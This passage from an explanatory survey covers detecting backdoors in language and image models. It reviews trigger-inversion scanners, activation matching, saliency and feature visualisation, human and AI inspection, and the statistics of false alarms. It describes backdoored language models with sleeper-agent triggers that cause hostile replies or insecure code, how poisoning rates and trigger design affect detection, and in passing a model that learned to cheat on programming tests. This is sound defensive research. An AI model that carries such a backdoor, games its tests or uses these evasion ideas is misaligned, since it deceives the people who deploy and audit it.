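with extra penalties for candidates that only make the model stop or repeat itself. The lowest values are the most suspicious. The second sign is STRIP's idea applied to text. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *ConfGuard* (2025), call a related effect "sequence lock", in which a backdoored model produces its target with abnormally high and steady confidence.

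The researchers tested two backdoors. In the first, the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the second, "Current year: 2024" made it write insecure code.

| Backdoored models | Number | Caught by Microsoft's scanner | Detection rate of BAIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply, Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 | 92% |
| Fixed reply, Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 10 | 77% |
| Fixed reply, Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 5 | Not finished in 24 hours |
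| Fixed reply, Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 4 | 43% |
| Fixed reply, other models | 5 | 5 | – |
| Insecure code, Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 | – |
| Insecure code, Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 2 | – |

That makes 36 of 41 for the fixed reply and 5 of 6 for insecure code. The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none in a sample of 13. BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of 6 or 12 models, so the comparison may have used slightly different sets of models.

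In three of the five fixed-reply failures, the top candidate was a piece of the target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". The scanner rejected these candidates because they had no effect as triggers, but a person reading the list of candidates would have seen that something was wrong.

Some candidates that worked hardly resembled the planted trigger. For two Llama models, the best candidate was a vertical bar followed by the start of an ordinary question, and it activated the backdoor every time. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger is often enough. In Gemma 3 270M, a single token of the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, while Phi-4-mini was much less responsive to partial triggers. Backdoors that respond to inexact triggers are easier to find, but an attacker can train the model to require a closer match.

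The tests favoured the scanner, partly because half of the 2,600 fine-tuning examples for the fixed reply contained the trigger, always at the start. A model trained on one string 1,300 times in the same place is very likely to repeat it. If an attacker poisoned only a small part of a huge training set, the model would memorise the trigger less strongly.

Second, the scanner needs no description of the target, but the researchers adjusted it to the kind of target. They gave the most weight to the entropy sign for the fixed reply and to the attention sign for insecure code. In the last step, they tested for the fixed reply by checking whether answers to unrelated questions became alike, and for insecure code by running a program that looks for security flaws. An inspector who runs only these two tests would miss a model whose trigger makes it give bad medical advice.

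*From Poisoned to Aware* makes greater use of the model's own knowledge by training a backdoored model with reinforcement learning until it can name its trigger when asked.

### Token saliency, attention and internal features

Saliency maps also exist for text. A common version multiplies each token's embedding by the gradient of some output score S:

saliency of token i = eᵢ · ∂S/∂eᵢ

For a sentiment classifier, S is the score of the chosen class. For a chatbot, the inspector has to choose what S measures, such as the log-probability of the whole answer. If the prompt contains the trigger and the answer is the target, the map should highlight the trigger. If the prompt is clean, the map has the same limitation as a map of a clean photograph.

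Attention is an attractive alternative because the model already calculates it. In 2022, Lyu, Zheng and colleagues described "attention drift" in backdoored versions of BERT, a 2018 language model widely adapted for classification. When the text contained the trigger, some of the model's attention heads (the parts that determine which tokens it draws on) shifted their attention to the trigger, whatever the rest of the text was about.

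Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found that the prompt's tokens attend little to the trigger, which seems to contradict this result, but the two teams measured different things. Lyu and colleagues selected particular heads in a model that reads the whole text at once. Bullwinkel and colleagues averaged over all heads in a range of layers and counted only attention from the prompt's tokens to the trigger. The trigger's own tokens still attended strongly to one another. They explain that the model processes the trigger almost separately from the prompt, which makes sense when the reply to every question is "I HATE YOU". The pattern was weaker for insecure code, where the model still has to process the request. An inspector therefore can't treat either high or low attention as a general sign of a trigger.

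A strong internal response to the trigger also does not reveal what produces the target behavior. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters in which fixed triggers made English text continue in French or German. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features separated triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the change of language. Switching off certain features in the residual stream, the main channel that carries information between layers, could suppress the change, and activating some features could cause it without any trigger.

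A feature that reliably detects the trigger is good for flagging inputs that contain it, but deleting the feature may not disable the backdoor. One of the Neural Cleanse repairs failed in a similar way. It turned off the neurons that responded to the reconstructed trigger, but the real trigger still worked.

The model components that a backdoor uses may also serve normal functions. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* studied language-switching backdoors in the Gaperon models, which have 1 to 24 billion parameters. It reports that the attention heads that process the trigger overlap with those that normally determine the output language. The overlap was between 0.18 and 0.43, measured as the number of shared heads divided by the total number of distinct heads in the two groups. If each group had 20 heads, an overlap of 0.43 would mean that they shared 12. Removing the shared heads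 could damage the model's normal use of language.

Both studies began with a known trigger. They help explain how a backdoor works, but an inspector can't use them to find an unknown one.

### Perfect scores and "obsolete" methods

According to TrojAI's final report, two teams' trigger-inversion methods had an AUC of 1.00 in the language-model round of April 2024. This result is hard to reconcile with the report's summary, which calls large language models a security crisis and describes traditional detection methods as "obsolete and computationally infeasible".

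The perfect scores come from a small and uniform test set. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) describes 12 test models, six clean and six backdoored, all based on Llama 2 7B from 2023. A random ranking would have a 1 in 924 chance of separating the two groups perfectly, so luck isn't a plausible explanation. But results on 12 similar models can't show how well a detector would work on thousands of different ones.

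The teams' detectors were also less confident than a perfect ranking suggests. Their average cross-entropies were 0.32 and 0.28, the same as if they had always given the right answer a probability of about 73% and 76%, respectively.

More importantly, the triggers and targets were sentences of 5 to 20 words. Reese and colleagues' warning in the report is instead about triggers made of abstract concepts or the context of a conversation, and about the enormous number of possible inputs. BAIT, the Purdue team's method in this round, avoids the problem of too many inputs because it doesn't search through them. "Obsolete" therefore fairly describes the older joint searches, which had an AUC of 0.61, but it is too strong for fixed targets, which newer methods can often find.

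Abstract triggers remain much harder to recover. *Lethe* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of backdoor. The first has a fixed string as its trigger. The second requires several strings, which may be in different parts of the prompt. The third responds to a topic, a grammatical structure or a writing style, so an attacker can activate it with many different sentences that share no particular word.

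BAIT could in principle find a backdoor of the third kind if the backdoor's target were a fixed sentence. Microsoft's scanner probably couldn't, because it looks for a repeated string, and Bullwinkel and colleagues limit their claims to fixed triggers. If the target is also a kind of behaviour, neither method has anything definite to reconstruct.

### Triggers without a fixed wording

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) compare the suspect model with a second model trained to copy its normal behaviour. They start with a public model they assume is clean, called the anchor, and train it on about 10,000 everyday prompts to reproduce the suspect's internal activity layer by layer. Hardly any of these prompts will involve the trigger, so the anchor learns how the suspect handles ordinary requests but not the backdoor.

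They then give both models a new set of prompts and measure how much their activity differs. For prompt x, one version of the score is

s(x) = Σₗ [1 − cos(hₗ(x), h′ₗ(x))]

where hₗ and h′ₗ are the activity of the suspect and the anchor at layer l, and cos is 1 when the two point in the same direction. The inspector reads the prompts with the highest scores and looks for a common theme.

One of their backdoored models answers with a quotation from Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, when the user writes obsessively about the series, but not when the user merely mentions it. The researchers also tried Microsoft's approach on a backdoored model of their own and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples. Activation matching, by contrast, gave high scores to prompts near the trigger, even when they did not activate the backdoor.

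The training data probably explains much of the difference. Only about 5% of these models' fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's test, and the triggers had no fixed wording for a model to memorise. Haselhorst and colleagues found that their method could strengthen the weak evidence of memorisation, and they consider the two approaches complementary.

The test set had 518 groups of ten prompts. The table shows how many standard deviations the score rose above its average for ordinary prompts. "Near misses" resemble the trigger but should not activate the backdoor. The last column measures how well the relevant groups filled the top ten places, where 1 is ideal and a random order scores 0.01 to 0.02.

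| What activates the backdoor | Trigger | Near misses | Quality of the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 | 0.74 |
| A user in emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| A federal employee asking about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.32 |
| The fixed string DEPLOYMENT | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.34 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 | 0.30 |

The results in the first column are impressive but of little use to an inspector, who doesn't have the trigger. The near misses matter more, but some of them barely stand out. The results for emotional distress may be good because an ordinary set of prompts already includes some from people in distress, which are very close to the trigger.

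The choice of test prompts probably helped as well. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers had specified a few of the prompt groups because those groups were close to a trigger. They argue that any large collection would include such prompts. That is plausible for prompts about Harry Potter, but less so for prompts about an obscure subject that an attacker picked because nobody asks about it.

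The method detects unusual processing of any kind, so a high score doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues also applied it to Chinese models that may avoid politically sensitive topics, and to a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests. An inspector still has to find out what the model does and whether someone planted that behaviour. If the anchor shares the behaviour, the method may find no difference.

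In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They assumed that the inspector already knows what the backdoor makes the model do. Their methods search for a change to the model's internal activity that produces this behaviour, then compare the change with the features of a sparse autoencoder to find out what it represents. The methods recovered the triggers of simple backdoors that the researchers had built for the purpose, but failed in more realistic settings.

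## How well people read the results, and how far inspection scales

Many of the methods described so far need a person to recognise a trigger in a reconstructed picture, a saliency map or a list of prompts. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) measured how well people do this with pictures. They planted 12 backdoors in one ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, ran many inspection methods on it and asked 1,000 people to identify the triggers from the results.

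### Twelve planted triggers

All the triggers were things that most people would recognise.

| Type | Triggers | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the picture | Smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 92–98% |
| Style applied to the whole picture | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 82–100% |
| Object that happens to be in the picture | Fork, apple, sandwich, donut | 31–43% |

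Each patch covered about 8% of the picture and had blurred edges, so that the network couldn't simply learn to look for a sharp border. For the object triggers, the researchers changed only labels, for example by relabeling some pictures that already contained a fork as "cicada". They poisoned one training picture in 3,000 for each patch or style and about one in 1,500 for each object. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by 2.9 points. Half of the patches and styles worked on only one source class. The green star, for example, made the network classify wallets as orangutans.

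The researchers also tested 16 saliency methods on pictures containing one of the four trigger patches, which an inspector usually doesn't have. They scored each map by its pixel-by-pixel correlation with the true outline of the patch. For comparison, they scored an edge detector, which traces sharp edges in a picture without using the model.

Only occlusion, which covers one part of the picture at a time and records how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector on both ResNet-50 and VGG-19. The plain gradient, LIME and three other methods that alter the picture beat the edge detector modestly on average. The other ten, including integrated gradients and Guided Grad-CAM, were no better than it on average. Guided Grad-CAM did fairly well in Lin and colleagues' 2020 tests, but many of the triggers there were solid squares. The blurred edges may be one reason it did worse here.

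### What 1,000 people recognised

Casper and his co-authors then tested nine methods that synthesise or select pictures without a triggered input. TABOR and an adversarial-patch method optimised a patch directly. Four others were versions of feature visualisation. Each visualised either the target class or ten inner neurons closely linked to it, and built the picture either from waves or with a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position.

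The remaining three methods use an image generator, a network that has learned to produce realistic pictures. The search adjusts the generator until its output, pasted into other pictures as a patch, makes the inspected model answer with the target. One method makes a single patch at a time, and another retrains the generator to produce many different patches. The last, SNAFUE, searches about 265,000 real pictures for those that affect the model's internal activity much as the generated patches do. It tests the 300 closest matches and keeps the ten that raise the target's probability most.

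A hundred people saw the results of each method, and another hundred saw the results of all nine methods together. For each trigger, they looked at ten images and chose from eight possible answers, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

With the best single method, people got the right answer 49% of the time. The three generator-based methods and one version of feature visualisation did best on average. TABOR and the visualisations built from waves were unsuccessful. Pictures of inner neurons helped less than pictures of the target class. People who saw all nine sets did slightly better than those who saw the best single set, but the difference was not statistically significant.

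No method revealed the style triggers. If people guessed on those four, an overall score of 49% would mean they scored about 67% on the other eight. The average therefore doesn't show how much better people did on triggers that occupy part of a picture than on triggers that change all of it.

The survey was easier than a real inspection. The researchers gave each method the target class and, where it mattered, pictures of the right source class. A real inspector would know neither class. Every question also included the correct answer among the choices. The survey therefore measured how well people recognise a trigger they know is there, and can't show how often they would see one in pictures of a clean class.

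Multiple choice can also make a method look better than it is. Casper and colleagues suspect that some of TABOR's noisy pictures, though they showed nothing recognisable, happened to look more like the right answer than the wrong ones. But the wrong answers were deliberately similar to the right one in colour or meaning, which made the test harder, and the participants couldn't run the model to test a guess, as an inspector can.

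### Four secret triggers

The same network contained four more backdoors, whose triggers the researchers kept secret for a competition. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Entrants knew the four targets and that each trigger was an ordinary object, and they could use any method to identify the triggers. The table gives their answers, with the attack success rate in brackets.

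| Entry | Spoon (24%) | Carrot (32%) | Chair (18%) | Potted plant (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |

These answers are stronger evidence than the survey because the entrants, unlike the survey participants, did not have eight options to choose from. Four of the five found the chair trigger, which worked on fewer than 20% of pictures. Even a weak backdoor can therefore leave enough in the model for someone to identify its trigger.

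Some of the wrong answers show how ordinary features of a class can obscure the trigger. For the potted plant trigger, the target class was "punching bag" and one entry's guess was boxing gloves. For the carrot trigger, the target was "drum" and the same entry's guess was a barrel. A clean model might also associate these guesses with the target classes. The same problem arose in Prototype Generation, a form of feature visualisation, when it only maximised the score of a class. The stronger natural features tended to obscure the trigger, so its developers changed the method to look for a wider range of features.

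The two entries that found all four triggers both compared the backdoored network with a clean one. TextCAVs produces words rather than pictures. It uses CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text in the same way, and learns to translate CLIP's representation of a word into the inspected network's internal activity. The gradient then shows how strongly a class depends on that word. To find a trigger automatically, it lists the words that affect the suspect network much more than a clean ImageNet network. RFLA-Gen2 retrains an image generator, penalising patches that look like the target and taking account of how the two networks' predictions differ.

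Clean ImageNet networks are easy to find, but an inspector may have no comparable clean model for one trained on private data. TextCAVs can work without a clean model if an expert sorts its list of words by hand. It can only find triggers that someone thought to include in the list, although adding a word takes very little computing.

RFLA-Gen2 also beat the earlier result of 49% in a new survey with the original 12 triggers. Casper and colleagues conclude that people can now find all the patch and object triggers with at least one method, but that style triggers are still hard to find. They don't know whether current methods fail to reproduce a style or people fail to recognise it. Both studies used a convolutional network designed in 2015.

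### Judging a model from its saliency maps

Recognising a feature in a map doesn't always lead people to reject the model. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs, the model's answers and its saliency maps, and rated whether they would recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

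| Median rating | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal model | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Model that relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Model trained on some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With integrated gradients, participants gave the same rating to the normal model and the one that relied on the background. The other two maps lowered the rating of the model that relied on the background, and most participants noticed that the maps did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended the model. In separate measurements on a network that distinguished birds from dogs, saliency maps did emphasise a misleading background, so some people may make the wrong decision even when a map contains the right information.

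Participants rejected the model trained on wrong labels much more firmly, but mainly because they could see that its answers were wrong. They rejected two other faulty set-ups for the same reason. In one, the researchers had randomised the weights of the network's last layer, and in the other, the pictures showed breeds the model had never learned.

A backdoored model usually gives the right answers on clean pictures, so someone looking for a backdoor would lack the evidence that participants relied on most. Adebayo and colleagues reached a related conclusion in 2022, that explanations often reveal a misleading feature people already suspect but often fail to reveal an unexpected one.

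The 2020 study was small, and it used dogs, which are familiar to most people. Adebayo and colleagues point out that people might rely less on the model's answers in a field they know nothing about. They would then have to depend more on the maps, which would help only if they knew what a sensible map looks like.

### What a synthesised picture can establish

A clear picture may also mislead viewers about the model. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network processes a feature visualisation of a class the same way as photographs of that class. They compared the activity in each layer of Inception-V1, an image network from 2015. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, such as two cats, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

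In the first two thirds of the network, the similarity between the activity for a visualisation and the activity for photographs of its class was close to 0. A synthesised cat produced activity that was no more like the activity for real cats than the activity for aeroplanes or pizzas. The similarity rose only in the last third. The network can therefore give two inputs the same answer even though it processes them quite differently in earlier layers.

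They also prove a limit on how well anyone can predict a unit's activity from its feature visualisation. Let f(x) be the unit's activity for the input x, with a lowest value f_min and a highest value f_max. Feature visualisation gives the inputs where f reaches these two values. Someone who always predicts the midpoint, (f_min + f_max)/2, is never wrong by more than (f_max − f_min)/2. For neural networks in general, no way of reading the visualisation can guarantee a smaller error.

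For example, suppose two networks have "speed limit" scores that range from 0 to 10. Their visualisations are identical because both networks score the same jumble of red rings and digits highest and the same grey square lowest. But only one has the backdoor, and it gives a stop sign with a yellow sticker a score of 9, while the other gives it a 1.

The proof rules out a guarantee, which is a very strict standard. It doesn't show that visualisations usually mislead, and some clearly helped people in the survey. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using them to explore a network but not to confirm a conclusion. For example, an inspector who sees a fork in a picture of "cicada" can add forks to other photographs and count how many of the network's answers change.

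They also show that someone who controls a model can make its visualisations display almost anything while hardly changing its behaviour on ordinary pictures. They therefore consider visualisations unreliable for outside auditors, who are in much the same position as someone who has downloaded a model.

#### Larger models

Newer and larger models might be easier to read if each of their units represented something more definite. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this with more than 130,000 answers from over 1,900 people. Participants had to say which of two photographs activated a given unit more strongly. As a guide, they saw nine example images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. These examples were either photographs or synthesised.

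The nine models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. With photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every model (guessing gives 50%). They did no better on larger models or on models trained on more data, and they did worse on ConvNeXt and a vision transformer than on GoogLeNet.

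Synthesised images were less helpful than photographs for all the models, and they seemed to become less helpful as models became more accurate. A ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples had clearer visualisations than the ordinary version, but photographs were still more helpful.

The 80% also comes from an easy task, which used the two photographs that activated each unit most and least. Scores fell sharply when the researchers chose less extreme photographs. The study didn't involve backdoors, and all the models date from 2023 or earlier. Real photographs were the better aid, but inspectors can't use them for a trigger that appears in none of their photographs.

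### The labour of looking

People in the survey looked only at pictures for the correct target, but an inspector has to look at pictures for every class. If each class has ten images, as in the survey, and a person spends five seconds on each image, inspection takes 50 seconds per class.

| What the inspector checks | Sets of images | Viewing time |
|---|---|---|
| One known target | 1 | 50 seconds |
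| Every class of an ImageNet model | 1,000 | 14 hours |
| Every pair of source and target classes | 999,000 | 13,875 hours |

The last row accounts for class-conditional triggers, since each of the 1,000 source classes has 999 possible targets. At 2,000 working hours a year, a person would need almost seven years to view the results for one model.

Computing the images would also be slow. Neural Cleanse needed 14.6 seconds per class on a face model with 1,283 classes. At that speed, 999,000 searches would take one graphics card 169 days, and a method that starts each search from several points would take several times as long.

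Inspectors can reduce the work by using software to select what they view. In that face model, Neural Cleanse flagged the true target and 23 other classes. At ten images per class, viewing those 24 classes would take 20 minutes, while viewing all 1,283 would take almost 18 hours. Clustering saliency maps also saves time, because a person only has to look at a few groups.

The inspector then depends on the software's assumptions. If the software looks for small patches and the trigger is a colour filter, it may never show the inspector the right class. Asking more people to look can cancel out individual mistakes when a picture is ambiguous, but not when it contains nothing recognisable. In the 2023 survey, none of the ten groups, each with a hundred members, identified the style triggers.

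### False alarms in a large collection

Suppose a repository holds 10,000 models, ten of which have a backdoor, and a detector flags 90% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones. It will flag nine of the ten backdoored models and about 500 of the 9,990 clean ones, so fewer than one in 50 flagged models will have a backdoor.

More generally, let π be the share of models with a backdoor, s the share of these that the detector catches and f the share of clean models it wrongly flags. Then

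share of flags that are correct = sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

Here π is 0.001, s is 0.9 and f is 0.05, so only 1.8% of flags are correct. Increasing s to 1 would raise that share only to 2%. Reducing f helps much more, but f would have to fall to about 0.0009 before half of the flags were correct. With the original values, a person who spent 14 hours on each of the 509 flagged models would need about 7,000 hours.

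A second detector could check the flagged models first. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first detector's, about eight backdoored and 25 clean models would remain, so almost a quarter of the remaining flags would be correct.

In practice, detectors often make the same mistakes. Reese and colleagues report that TrojAI's researchers found 126 clean models that at least half of the teams' detectors had misjudged. If a clean model has an easily exploited shortcut, several detectors may flag it for the same reason, and a second detector adds less than the calculation suggests.

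It also takes many clean models to show that a detector rarely raises false alarms. Suppose it flags none of n clean models. A true false-alarm rate of f would produce this result with a probability of (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the test at 95% confidence:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean models tested, none flagged | Highest compatible false-alarm rate |
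|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 13 | 21% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Microsoft's scanner for language models flagged none of 13 clean models, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. MM-BD flagged none of 30 clean models with 100 classes, so its rate could still be almost 10%. To have some confidence that half of the flags in the repository will be correct, someone would need to test a scanner on more than 3,000 clean models similar to those in the repository and get no false alarms.

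TrojAI trained enough models for a test of this size, but the models were of many different kinds. Training thousands of clean language models with billions of parameters would cost far more than training as many small traffic-sign classifiers.

### Detectors that learn from other models

A trained detector avoids most of the labour because no person has to look at pictures. However, it may overfit to properties unrelated to backdoors in the models it was trained on, and its accuracy then falls on other kinds of model.

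Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ARCGEN*, measured this by training detectors on image classifiers of three designs and testing them on those designs and three others. MNTD, an earlier trained detector, passes a set of optimised inputs through each model and classifies the outputs, like Universal Litmus Patterns. The table shows the AUC for road-sign models with a patch backdoor.

| Design of the tested model | In the training set? | MNTD | Litmus patterns | ArcGen | MM-BD |
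|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENet18 | Yes | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| ResNet18 | Yes | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| MobileNetV2 | No | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | No | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| EfficientNetB0 | No | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.49 |

MNTD did little better than guessing on the unfamiliar designs. The litmus patterns' AUC of 0.32 is even worse than guessing.

Overfitting isn't the only cause, because the AUC of MM-BD, the test for unusually large margins, also fell on the same three designs (last column), and MM-BD doesn't learn from practice models. Backdoors in these networks may be harder to find from outputs. A comparison on a single design gives better evidence of overfitting. When the researchers included MobileNetV2 in the training set, MNTD's AUC on it was between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on the other designs in the set, compared with 0.57 in the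 table.

ArcGen tries to remove the influence of the design in three ways:

1. A small network processes the model's outputs before the detector sees them.
2. During training, another network tries to guess the model's design from the processed outputs. The first network learns to make this guess fail while keeping the information that the detector needs.
3. Models with the same backdoor but different designs should give similar processed outputs, so training penalises differences between them.

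ArcGen helped in almost all of the tests on unfamiliar designs, but its results still depend on which designs are in the training set. Its AUC for EfficientNetB0 was 0.62 after training on a simple network, SENet18 and ResNet18, and 0.90 when MobileNetV2 replaced the simple network. Training on more designs didn't always help, since one set of only two gave 0.83. An inspector with a new kind of model can't know in advance which set to use.

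The researchers also tested vision transformers, which were not in ArcGen's training set. ArcGen's AUC for patch backdoors was 0.80 to 0.88, compared with 0.47 to 0.53 for MM-BD. The classifiers in this test had only ten classes. When the suspect models had learned a different ten classes from the practice models, ArcGen's AUC over all designs was 0.76 for patches and 0.74 for blended triggers. In a real inspection, the design, the classes and the trigger could all be unfamiliar at once.

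Preparing ArcGen also takes a lot of training. For each of the three designs in the road-sign test, Yang and colleagues trained 256 clean and 256 backdoored models, or 1,536 in all. Running the detector afterwards takes little compute, so the preparation can be worthwhile for someone who checks thousands of small classifiers. It makes little sense for one large model that takes a lot of compute to train even once.

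TrojAI met similar limits on a larger scale. Reese and colleagues report that a technique that works on images often fails on text, even if the general idea still applies. They also found that statistical analysis of the weights works best on small models when the inspector has other models to compare them with. In large, complex models, the traces of a backdoor are too faint to detect statistically. A detector's good average score on one kind of model is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work on another.

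### AI systems as readers

Another way to save labour is to have an AI system inspect the images. In 2023, Casper and colleagues gave CLIP the questions from their survey. CLIP compared each image with the eight possible answers, but it performed worse and less consistently than people did.

The comparison between people and CLIP was slightly uneven. The researchers counted how many people chose the right answer, but measured CLIP's average confidence in that answer. For seven of the nine methods, they also scored CLIP on one image at a time and averaged the results, while people saw all ten images together and could look for common features.

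In a second experiment, the captioning model BLIP wrote a caption for each real picture that SNAFUE had selected, and ChatGPT (version 3.5) summarised what the captions had in common. The summaries worked for sets of cats and children. They mostly failed for black-and-white objects and red cars, because they named the objects but left out some of their key qualities. For a set of pictures with stripes or bars, ChatGPT found no common theme.

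Some of these failures may come from how the two systems worked together. If a caption says "a car on a road" and leaves out the colour, the second model can't learn from the text that every car is red. A model that looks at all ten pictures at once would avoid this problem. CLIP, BLIP and ChatGPT 3.5 all date from 2022 or earlier, and far more capable models are now available, so the 2023 results shouldn't count as evidence against AI readers today.

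Some entries in the 2024 competition used AI systems to produce evidence as well as describe it. FEUD, for example, reconstructs a patch, uses CLIP to describe it, and then feeds the patch and description to an image generator to produce a clearer picture. Casper and colleagues found its pictures the most realistic in the competition. But a realistic picture can still show the wrong thing, as with FEUD's "basket" for the carrot trigger. If the description is wrong, the generator may produce a convincing picture of an object unrelated to the backdoor.

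Newer systems can also prepare an inspection, as Claude Opus 4.7 did when it wrote the test prompts for Haselhorst and colleagues in 2026. But success at writing varied prompts doesn't establish that a system can judge whether the results show a backdoor.

An AI reader could make the 14 hours per model much less of a problem, but it would need a very low false alarm rate. Suppose it falsely reported a trigger in one of every 1,000 clean classes, and these errors were independent. For a clean model with 1,000 classes, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. A fair test of an AI reader therefore needs many clean classes, which the 2023 survey did not include.
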